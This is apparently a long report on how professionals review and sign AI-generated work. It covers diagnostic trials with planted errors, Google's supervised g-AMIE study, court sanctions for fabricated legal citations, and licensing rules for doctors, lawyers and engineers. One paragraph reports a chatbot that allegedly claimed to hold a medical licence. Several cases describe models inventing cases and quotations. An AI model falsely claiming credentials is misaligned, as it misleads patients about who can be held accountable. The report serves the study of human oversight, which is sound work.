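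Neither logs nor reruns make a reason binding in future. If an engineer assures the board that she will confirm the use of every room, the board can discipline her if she doesn't. A model's assurance in one conversation has no effect on the next unless someone changes the model's instructions, stored notes or training. The design office or developer would have to make the commitment, and a regulator could test it by running old cases through each new version of the model.

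## Studies of people who sign for AI work

A model's assurance that its work is correct doesn't bind anyone, so most organisations that use AI have a professional read, correct and sign the result. This gives the client someone to sue and a licensing board someone to discipline. What the professional does before signing determines whether the client also gets a real check. Researchers have studied this mostly among doctors.

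### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, and training does not seem to remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

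Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent for their reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

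Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it got only about 62 per cent of the flawed ones right. On that assumption, the doctors overcame many of the planted errors, but the errors still lowered their score on those cases by nearly 29 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Another experiment suggests it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy to well below baseline.

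In the Pakistani trial, the AI advice contained errors in half the cases, far more than any hospital would knowingly accept. If a model's advice were wrong in 5 per cent of cases and each error lowered accuracy by the same 29 points, average accuracy would fall by only about 1.4 points. The drop per error could be larger, though, because a doctor who has seen 19 good suggestions in a row may be less alert to a bad one.

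In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

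*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when a model's explanation came first.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of medical consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. If doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. But nobody planted errors in the chatbot's work, so the trial does not show how doctors would have handled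 a wrong assessment. Similar notes could also mean that doctors ignored the chatbot, or that its assessments usually matched theirs.

### Google's test of a supervising doctor

In those experiments, doctors diagnosed the cases themselves and could accept or ignore the AI's advice. But a professional who signs for a model's work may not be involved until the end. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such an arrangement at Google.

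The g-AMIE system interviews a patient by text message. It must not offer the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a second AI agent screens each message for such advice before the patient sees it. When g-AMIE has enough information, it writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A supervising doctor later reads the note alongside the full transcript. She can edit the note and the message. She then decides whether to send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, and she is responsible for that decision.

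Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a primary care doctor who had recently qualified for independent practice. The two human groups also had to take a history without giving advice, then write a note and a draft message. Twenty doctors with a median of 12 years' experience acted as supervisors. They did not know who had conducted each interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. A separate panel of doctors then rated the results.

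| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, as marked by a model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Panel rated the notes, edits and decision favourably overall | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

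The arrangement with g-AMIE produced the best results, and supervisors needed about 60 per cent of the time that doctors had spent on complete text consultations in an earlier Google study. At that rate, one doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. However, this comparison is between two studies. Supervisors also spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's notes than on those of the human groups, probably because g-AMIE wrote much more.

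The supervisors' contribution is less clear. They accepted g-AMIE's message in 93.3 per cent of scenarios, but the panel was satisfied with their decision in only half. The usual complaint was that they had not edited the notes appropriately. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Their edits helped more when the original work was poorer, improving 12 of the early-career doctors' diagnoses.

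All three groups sometimes recorded facts that the patient had not given, though g-AMIE did so slightly less often than the others. Vedadi and colleagues found that supervisors consistently corrected these errors. Supervisors also commonly added tests or recommended more urgent care. Some of their edits may have had nothing to do with accuracy, since they also shortened notes and adapted them for billing, and the panel may have had different priorities. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that supervision did harm, but better evidence that a signature from an experienced, conscientious doctor does not necessarily improve a diagnosis.

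Interviews with seven of the supervisors suggest one reason. They felt that the system gave them too little opportunity to contact the patient or escalate the case. They could read every answer the patient had given, but to ask another question they had to reject the message and request a new consultation. On average, g-AMIE asked about 64 per cent of the warning signs listed for each scenario. Good doctors would not ask about all of them either, but a supervisor who wanted to know about a sign g-AMIE had not asked about would not find it in the transcript.

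The study used actors and typed conversations, and the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working. Vedadi and colleagues say it probably underestimates what clinicians can do. g-AMIE was also built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long surpassed. A better model would leave supervisors with fewer errors to find, but it would not give them more contact with patients.

### Colonoscopy without AI

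Reviewers also have to stay skilled enough to notice a model's mistakes. The best-known evidence that they may lose this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to this help performed without it.

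A study of colonoscopies covered four centres in Poland that began to use AI routinely in late 2021. Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4 per cent). HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

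The study compared the same centres before and after exposure to AI, with no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Other changes around the same time, such as in workload or the kind of patient, could have contributed to the fall. The kind of patient matters because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds were still about 31 per cent lower with exposure to AI, but the researchers could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

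The study also measured how well doctors found adenomas by themselves, which is a different skill from noticing that an AI has missed one. The two skills are probably related, since a doctor who has stopped searching the bowel wall will see only what the system marks. But a doctor could get slightly worse at finding adenomas alone and still be good at reviewing the AI's work.

Other doctors disagreed about how to interpret the result. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) thought it was no reason to give up AI. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They called this skill reallocation and considered it unsafe only if hospitals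 fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, writing in the same journal, were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less over the bowel lining and mistook more normal tissue for polyps. They thought this suggested that the doctors were waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching. They also pointed out that current systems do not warn doctors when they have not viewed part of the lining.

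In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for controlled trials to test whether the effect is real. They added that if doctors in the control group of an AI trial have already lost some skill through using AI elsewhere, the trial will exaggerate the benefit of AI. Bauer notes that the journal has since published a correction to the paper, and treats the result as one rough figure among several.

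The argument that AI deskills people therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and one suggestive study. If the mechanism is real, better models will not remove it. Bauer's formula for keeping staff skilled implies that radiologists whose AI fails on one case in ten must still work through about 92 per cent of cases, though it leaves out anything they learn from ordinary practice.

### More work than reviewers can read

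A skilled reviewer can still run out of time, because a model can produce work much faster than anyone can check it. In one example from *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026), investigators examined 300 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference and found at least 50 with fabricated citations. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers without noticing the fabrications. Any of them could have caught the problem by looking up the references, but doing so for every paper would have taken far more time than they had.

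The maintainers of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, invited the public to report security flaws. In 2025 about a fifth of the reports were AI-generated, and the share of all reports that described a real flaw fell to about 5 per cent, so the maintainers had to read about 20 to find one worth acting on. The lead maintainer considered ending the payments that attracted these reports.

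Cao sets out a rule for when checking is worthwhile:

g × Δq ≥ c

Here g is how reliably an inspection can tell good work from bad, Δq is the difference in value between the two, and c is the cost of the inspection. If an inspection is 80 per cent reliable and the difference is worth $500, checking is worth up to $400. AI can make checking less worthwhile by making bad work look better, which lowers g, or by forcing the reviewer to inspect more closely, which raises c.

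The rule treats each item separately, but a reviewer has limited time each day. If an office uses a model to produce twice as many drawings, its engineer must either halve the time she spends on each one or leave half of them waiting. The office will be tempted to have her halve the time, because every drawing can then go out sealed and on schedule.

Cao's examples support a broader argument about the decline of human learning, but they don't measure how much AI worsened review. Reviewers may have missed false citations before language models existed. Cao also says checking remains intact in clinical medicine, because mistakes there are so serious and clinicians still review what the AI writes. The experiments on doctors give reason to doubt this, because they show that doctors can review a model's advice and still accept its errors.

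### How mock jurors judge radiologists

The threat of a lawsuit should encourage professionals to check the AI's work, but the blame they face also depends on how they used the AI. Bernstein and colleagues studied this by asking members of the public to judge a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises two of their studies. In the first, published in NEJM AI in 2025, 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The second appeared in Nature Health in March 2026.

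| Study | What the mock jurors learned | Share siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM AI | No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| NEJM AI | An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| NEJM AI | An AI had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |
| Nature Health | The radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's flag | About 75% |
| Nature Health | The radiologist read the scan before the AI's flag and again after it | 53% |

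The AI's flag raised the share siding with the patient by almost 17 points, probably because the mistake looked easier to avoid when the AI had pointed out the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. Telling people about the false alarms lowered the share by 24 points. If half of the flags are wrong, a careful radiologist will often have good reason to dismiss one. The share was then 7.5 points lower than in the case without AI, but that difference could be due to chance, because the 652 people were split among at least three versions.

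Whether the radiologist read the scan before or after seeing the AI's flag made a similar difference. Jurors may have thought a radiologist who read it first was careful, because she had evidently formed her own opinion. One who read it only after seeing the flag might seem to have relied on the AI in every case except this one, where the flag was correct.

In all these versions, the radiologist missed the same kind of finding and the patient was harmed as a result. Jurors were responding to how she worked and what they knew about the tool. A hospital could therefore reduce its doctors' legal risk by having them glance at each scan before switching on the AI, even if that glance caught nothing. It could also obtain and keep the AI's false-alarm rate, which would help the defence but would help patients only if doctors also used it to decide which flags to pursue.

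The threat of blame can also discourage independent judgement. A radiologist who dismisses a flag and turns out to be wrong will have to explain in court why she dismissed it. If she follows a false alarm, the patient will probably have an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. This pressure helps the patient when the AI is right. But she is there to overrule the AI when it is wrong, and jurors appear ready to punish her if she overrules it and it turns out to have been right.

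These were imaginary cases, however. People who read about a case may decide differently from a jury that hears witnesses and deliberates.

### Signing without checking

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 treatment plans and gets 20 wrong. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each plan catches 16 of the errors, so 4 reach patients. If her employer allows only one minute per plan, it saves 150 hours of her time, but she catches only 4 errors and 16 reach patients. Either way, she signs all 1,000 plans, and an injured patient can sue her.

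A lack of information or skill can have the same effect as a lack of time. A doctor with an hour for each plan may still miss an error if she cannot speak to the patient, or if she has not treated anyone without AI for years. She then serves mainly as what Elish called a moral crumple zone, taking the legal blame for errors she had little chance of catching. According to Nonalgorithmic, such a review would not count as meaningful under a draft Utah law.

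Accountability still serves some of its purposes, because the patient may recover money from the doctor or her insurer and the board can call a hearing. But penalties make a professional more careful only if she can be. If she can't slow down or talk to patients, a larger penalty will make her leave the job or buy more insurance, and the same number of errors will get through. In that case, her employer should bear at least part of the cost, because it decides how much time she has.

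An organisation can't judge its reviews by counting signatures or approvals. In Google's study, supervisors accepted exactly the same share of messages from g-AMIE as from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although g-AMIE's diagnoses were considerably better. A low rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless either, because the work may be good. To check whether its reviews work, the organisation could plant known errors among real cases, as the researchers in Pakistan did, or track patients' outcomes, as the MASAI trial of breast screening did.

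### When review worked

In a second trial of doctors, which used the same design of six cases with errors planted in three, information about the AI's reliability reduced the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Half saw only its suggestions. The others also saw its accuracy on a benchmark, and each suggestion came with a score and a red, amber or green light showing how far to trust it. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher on average, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

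The warnings showed doctors which cases deserved attention, which helps anyone with too many to check. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it does not show which helped. The lights were also based on the average rating from three other language models. Models often make the same mistakes, so all three may rate a wrong diagnosis highly, and a green light could then make the doctor more confident in it.

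Human checking has worked very well for notes that software produces from speech. *For the record*, a review of this technology in healthcare, reports that checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Someone who was in the room or can listen to a recording can recognise such errors fairly easily by comparing the note with what was said. Omissions were harder to catch because nothing in the note marks them. Checking also took time, with clinicians in one simulation spending an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

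People also seem to check more carefully when they deal with the client themselves. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. Few found drafting difficult, and most of the effort went into making an AI's draft fit to send to a client. They checked it against the standards of their field, searched for real sources when the model's references failed, corrected its mistakes about local institutions, and refused to delegate some tasks. The person using the tool often also knew the client and stood to lose the business if the work was bad. But these are their own accounts, and nobody measured how many errors they missed.

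Having reviewers form their own opinion before they see the model's answer is promising. The Columbia research suggests that they would defer less to the model, and the mock-jury study suggests that they would face less blame. They would also keep practising the skill they need to review its work. However, they would have to do much of the job themselves, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save. An office could limit this extra work by asking for an unaided opinion only on the riskiest cases and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample would also show how often reviewers and the model disagree, and an outside expert could then find out which was right.

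## Court cases and professional rules on unchecked AI work

Lawyers' mistakes with AI are the best documented, because an opponent reads each court filing closely and a judge can summon whoever signed it. In most of these cases, a simple check would have caught the mistake, but somebody assumed that somebody else had already checked.

### Five cases that did not exist

In the High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a man challenged the council for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. A trainee barrister drafted and signed the legal grounds for his claim. She cited five cases that do not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to house him during the review, when the Act only allowed it to.

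The law centre that hired the barrister never checked the cases its barristers cited. She said nobody at her chambers checked her written work either, but her chambers disputed this. The council's solicitor looked for the five cases and reported that he could not find them. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times and never received any. It then sent the council a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problems as cosmetic. The supervising solicitor's only change was to replace "I" and "me" with "we".

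A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to each pay the council £2,000 and had the matter referred to their regulators. By then the council had housed the man, so the false cases did not affect the outcome. The High Court later considered contempt of court proceedings, which can lead to prison, but decided not to start them.

Nobody proved that AI was involved. The barrister denied using it for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without recognising them. The first judge rejected her account of where the cases came from but could not decide whether she had used AI. On a senior colleague's advice, she had since deleted her list of cases, so the High Court could not trace their source.

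Other records did help the law centre's paralegal. She had sent the reply to the council, and the first judge could not have known that she hadn't written it. After the client waived confidentiality, internal emails and call notes showed that she had referred everything to the solicitor or the barrister, and the High Court cleared her completely.

The court also held that lawyers must check AI research whether they did it themselves or relied on someone else's, just as they answer for a trainee's work. The judges warned heads of chambers and managing partners that in future cases the court would ask what they had done to prevent such failures.

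### Three lawyers and their firm

The law centre was a charity with little money and too many cases. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, worked for Butler Snow, a large firm that paid for the best research databases. Since June 2023, the firm had required written permission to use language models for research, and full checks of their output.

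The firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. Two routine motions contained a total of five false citations. William Cranford drafted both motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner who supervised him, wanted cases to support two fairly uncontroversial points, so he asked ChatGPT and added the citations it gave without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He did not usually check citations that came from a supervisor. William Lunsford, who led the group, did not read the first motion. He skimmed the second, looking mainly at the facts and headings, because Reeves had already reviewed it.

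Three experienced lawyers had therefore handled the second motion, and none of them had opened a law report. The extra reviewers provided no additional check because each relied on the one before.

The prisoner's lawyers spotted the false citations, and Judge Anna Manasco searched for the cases herself before calling a hearing. She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer in their firm. Most earlier courts had imposed fines of $500 to $5,000 for similar conduct. Manasco reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases. She also could not leave the matter to the client, because the state attorney general's office still wanted Lunsford to represent it.

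Manasco released Butler Snow without a penalty, partly because the firm had warned its lawyers early and responded to the failure by checking its other filings and paying a second firm to do the same. The result also depended on a gap in the rules. The usual federal rule on false filings makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, but it doesn't cover these motions, which concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Manasco had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found this in the three lawyers' conduct but not in the firm's. If the same citations had appeared in another kind of motion, the firm might have shared the penalty.

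Manasco did not hold lawyers responsible just because their names were on the motions, and also released two named lawyers who had played no part in them. Cranford had listed one of the two by mistake. Lunsford had not used ChatGPT or filed anything, but he had let Cranford use his name and had never required anybody to check.

The corrected motions cited real cases for the same points of law, and the firm asked the judge to take this into account. She refused, calling it pure luck. Reducing the sanction for this reason would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip the check. A later article, EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?*, questions such harsh sanctions because the harm is typically small, and urges courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't help Reeves, who admitted that he knew the firm's policy and broke it.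 It helps Cranford more, because he didn't know that ChatGPT had supplied the citations, although he vouched for them by signing and a single search would have exposed the problem.

### A second review that also failed

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). Opposing lawyers, this time from Boies Schiller Flexner, identified some of the errors in a public filing (The Star, *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says*, 2026).

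Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, apologised for the mistakes in a letter to the judge and admitted that the firm had not followed its own protocols, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The letter came with a schedule of the errors. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) adds that the firm had reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI. Mukunda (2026) points out in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* that a secondary review had also failed.

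Deterministic checks could do part of this work. A program can look up whether a case exists and compare a quotation with the original, even just before an emergency hearing. After its own failure, Butler Snow promised to check before every filing that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. Software could do the first check and much of the second, but deciding whether a real case supports the argument still requires reading it.

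### Work that no opponent reads

Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government had no opposing side to check it. The employment department paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The published version cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught these errors. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, happened to read the report and noticed that something was wrong.

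In October Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report, which disclosed the firm's use of a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. The firm was accountable to its client under a contract, but management consultants don't need a licence, so no board could summon the people who wrote the report or stop them from writing another.

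In May 2026 Pennsylvania took action over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to hold a medical licence. Someone who believes such a claim will also assume that a medical board has examined the adviser and can strike it off. States publish registers of licensed doctors, but a patient has to think to check them. Because a chatbot has no licence to revoke, a state that wants to stop it must proceed against its provider. The allegation doesn't establish that any patient received bad advice, but falsely claiming a licence would be a harm in itself.

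### What the counts leave out

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. The Law Gazette notes that a number of investigations were still under way, so not all of the reports are findings of misconduct. Some of the issues concern supervision or confidential information rather than invented cases.

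The best-known public count is a database of court cases run by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It had 234 cases worldwide when EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* discussed the Alabama order of July 2025. Mukunda reports that it had 1,333 by April 2026, many from small firms and people without lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives more than 2,293, though its abstract, presumably written earlier, gives "more than 1,500".

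The growth doesn't mean models became less accurate. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1 per cent in 2023 to about 18 per cent in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but AI use has clearly grown. Opponents and judges have probably also become quicker to look for invented cases.

The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI. If a million did and the database captured every faulty one, the rate would be about 0.23 per cent. If the database captured only one in ten faulty filings, the rate would be 2.3 per cent. If 20 million filings used AI and the database was complete, the rate would be about 0.01 per cent. The same count therefore fits rates that differ 200-fold.

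Even a correct rate would depend on how well lawyers check drafts as well as how often models make errors. If a model invents a case in one draft out of ten and the lawyer catches nine out of ten of those, one filing in a hundred will contain an invented case. Some entries may not involve AI at all, since lawyers deny using it and courts can't always tell.

The count also overrepresents mistakes that are easy to see. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case or a false quotation, from errors of omission, such as a binding precedent that the draft never mentions. An opponent can find errors of commission by checking what the draft says, but can find omissions only by redoing the research. A client could lose because of a missing precedent without the case ever reaching a database of AI errors.

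In the Alabama case, 28 lawyers from an outside firm hired by Butler Snow checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 other filings and found no more invented ones. The five known invented citations are about 0.2 per cent of that total. But according to the lawyers, only the two faulty motions used citations from ChatGPT, so the figure mostly reflects research done without it.

Tests with a fixed set of questions can measure an error rate. Williams cites one in which general-purpose models answered 58 to 82 per cent of case-law questions wrongly, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Those tests used older tools, and a wrong answer to a researcher's question would have to pass through several more steps before it became a false statement in court.

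### What the rules ask for

Professional bodies have mainly applied existing duties to the use of AI. They agree that the professional remains responsible, but differ on whether she must get the work right, follow certain steps, or be able to do the work herself.

The SRA comes closest to judging the result rather than the method. Its *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published in August, tells solicitors that the SRA sets standards without prescribing how to meet them. It says solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and supports their argument. Relying on an AI output would not be a suitable defence for a false citation. The notice also reminds firms that they need effective supervision and controls, and that at least one person supervising their regulated work must have practised as a lawyer for three years.

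The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, deals more with how lawyers should check AI output. As Williams describes it, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results, and may also draw on other people's expertise. Two lawyers using the same model could therefore check different amounts of its output and both comply.

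Engineers have two sets of guidance, which are similar except on the question of skill. One is Position Statement 6.10, which NCEES adopted in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees but noted that it was not part of Idaho law or rule. Under the statement, engineers should independently check AI outputs before using them and document the methods, data sources and assumptions. They must not use AI to work outside their competence.

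The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors requires an engineer in responsible charge to be able to reproduce AI output without the tool. The engineer must also verify the data she gives a model and keep detailed records.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance in June 2025 on how firms might introduce AI tools and what they should document about them. It also reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools, and found that they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A firm could therefore fully document its approval of a tool without knowing whether its audits had improved.

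| Source | The result it requires | The process it requires | The person it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRA | Cited cases are genuine, relevant and verifiable | Effective supervision and controls, with the method left to the firm | A supervisor with at least three years in practice |
| American Bar Association, Opinion 512 | Competent work for the client | Checks in proportion to the tool and the task | Someone with a reasonable understanding of the tool |
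| NCEES, Position Statement 6.10 | Outputs that meet professional standards and protect the public | Independent checks and documented assumptions | An engineer competent in the field |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Outputs that meet professional standards | Verified inputs, involvement throughout and detailed records | An engineer who can reproduce the output without AI |
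| Financial Reporting Council | Audits that meet existing standards | Documentation of the tool and its use | Auditors who remain responsible for the opinion |

These differences matter more as models improve. A model that never invented a case would meet the SRA's standard for citations as well as any trainee could. It could also do many of the checks in the second column and keep the records. But it could not give an engineer the ability to reproduce its work, and using it for long enough might weaken that ability.

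How strict North Carolina's rule is depends on what "reproduce" means. An engineer can recalculate the bending moment in the school's beam by hand or with ordinary software, which the rule allows. But suppose a model searches 50,000 roof layouts and finds one that uses 15 per cent less steel. She can verify that this layout is strong enough, but she might never have found it herself. She can seal the roof if reproducing the output means confirming the calculations, but not if it means arriving at the same design. In the second case, the client has to pay for the extra steel.

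### Process in place of evidence

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, examined the state's rules and guidance on AI in legal work. A model rule that judges there may adopt from June 2026 requires lawyers to understand each tool's capabilities and limitations and to review AI-assisted filings carefully. By signing a filing, lawyers certify that they have done so. But they lack reliable data on how often their tools misstate judgments or which tasks the tools do badly. Williams argues that institutions without this evidence ask for training, checklists and human review instead.

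In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams cites, a law firm had a written policy that required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented material. Williams argues that this happened because the policy did not specify how much verification the tool and the task required.

That explanation fits some errors better than others. Nobody needs an error rate to know that a cited case must exist. Reeves did not follow a clear policy or use a database that would have shown whether a case existed. More evidence about ChatGPT would probably have made no difference to him. Such evidence would help a lawyer who has checked every citation and must decide how long to spend looking for a precedent the model may have missed.

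New York's courts have declared general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing by their own judges and staff. Approval by the court system's technology division means that a tool is technically safe to use, not that it is good at any particular legal task, though a busy clerk could easily assume it means both.

### When checking costs almost as much as the work

Suppose a brief takes a lawyer ten hours, six for research and four for writing. A model drafts it in a few minutes. Reading the cited cases to confirm that they exist and support the argument takes two hours. Making sure that no important case is missing means repeating the six hours of research. A full check therefore takes eight hours, so using the model saves only about two. Williams calls this the verification-value paradox, in which checking uses up most of what the tool saved.

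He gives the lawyer five options when checking is costly:

1. She can decline the task.
2. She can do it without the tool.
3. She can divide it up, and use the tool only for parts where she knows how well it performs and can check the output.
4. She can use the tool and verify everything, even if that means redoing the work.
5. She can verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and sign.

She may not rely on the tool without any review. The rules permit all five options, though some could still expose her to liability if the work is wrong.

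For the brief, the fifth option takes two hours and saves eight, so it will tempt any lawyer who charges a fixed fee or has another deadline. Her client may not know, because her signature looks the same after two hours of checking as after eight. The third option is usually safer. She could do the research herself, have the model draft from the cases she chose, and then compare the draft with those cases. The research would take six hours and the checking perhaps two, which saves no more time than the full check. But the model's selection of cases could not mislead her, because she would have done the research before reading the draft.

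The fourth option also explains why evidence about a tool is worth money. If a test showed that a model missed an important precedent in fewer than one brief in 1,000, a lawyer might reasonably skip the second round of research. Opinion 512 would allow this if the test resembled her own work and the model had not changed since. Williams warns that a model can change while keeping the same name.

### Whether the rules protect professional incomes

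Licensed professionals, or bodies that represent them, write many of these rules, and the rules keep licensed professionals in work, so critics can fairly ask who benefits. If an engineer must be able to reproduce everything a model produces, a client will always have to pay for an engineer. Many people already can't afford a professional. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. Someone facing eviction without a lawyer may get no help at all unless they use an unchecked model.

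But unchecked work harms people who never chose the cheaper service. Haringey council had to search for cases that did not exist. A prisoner's lawyers in Alabama had to do the same, and the court stayed the case for 30 days so that new lawyers could prepare. The duty to check also applies to people who have no professional income to protect. In New York, people who represent themselves have the same duties as lawyers when they sign a filing. The SRA has even authorised a law firm built around AI, which suggests that its main aim is not to keep work for human solicitors.

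This reply supports a duty to check better than it supports reserving the check for a licensed person. A rule about results protects the council and the prisoner whoever does the work, and it allows a cheaper service that gets things right. North Carolina's rule would exclude such a service even if its designs contained fewer serious errors than engineers' own. The board does have a reason unrelated to income, which is that it also expects the engineer to be able to answer questions about the decisions in the design. Whether that justifies paying for an engineer on every job depends on how often her answers would reveal a mistake that an independent test of the design would miss. Neither the boards nor their critics have measured this.

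## Services that run without a person approving each case

A few services already run without a professional approving every case, or have permission to move to that arrangement. They renew prescriptions, test the eyes of people with diabetes, drive taxis and recover small debts. The prescription service, in Utah, comes closest to relying on general capability, because it is built from language models and its developer supported its application with results from a different medical task.

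### The agreement with Doctronic

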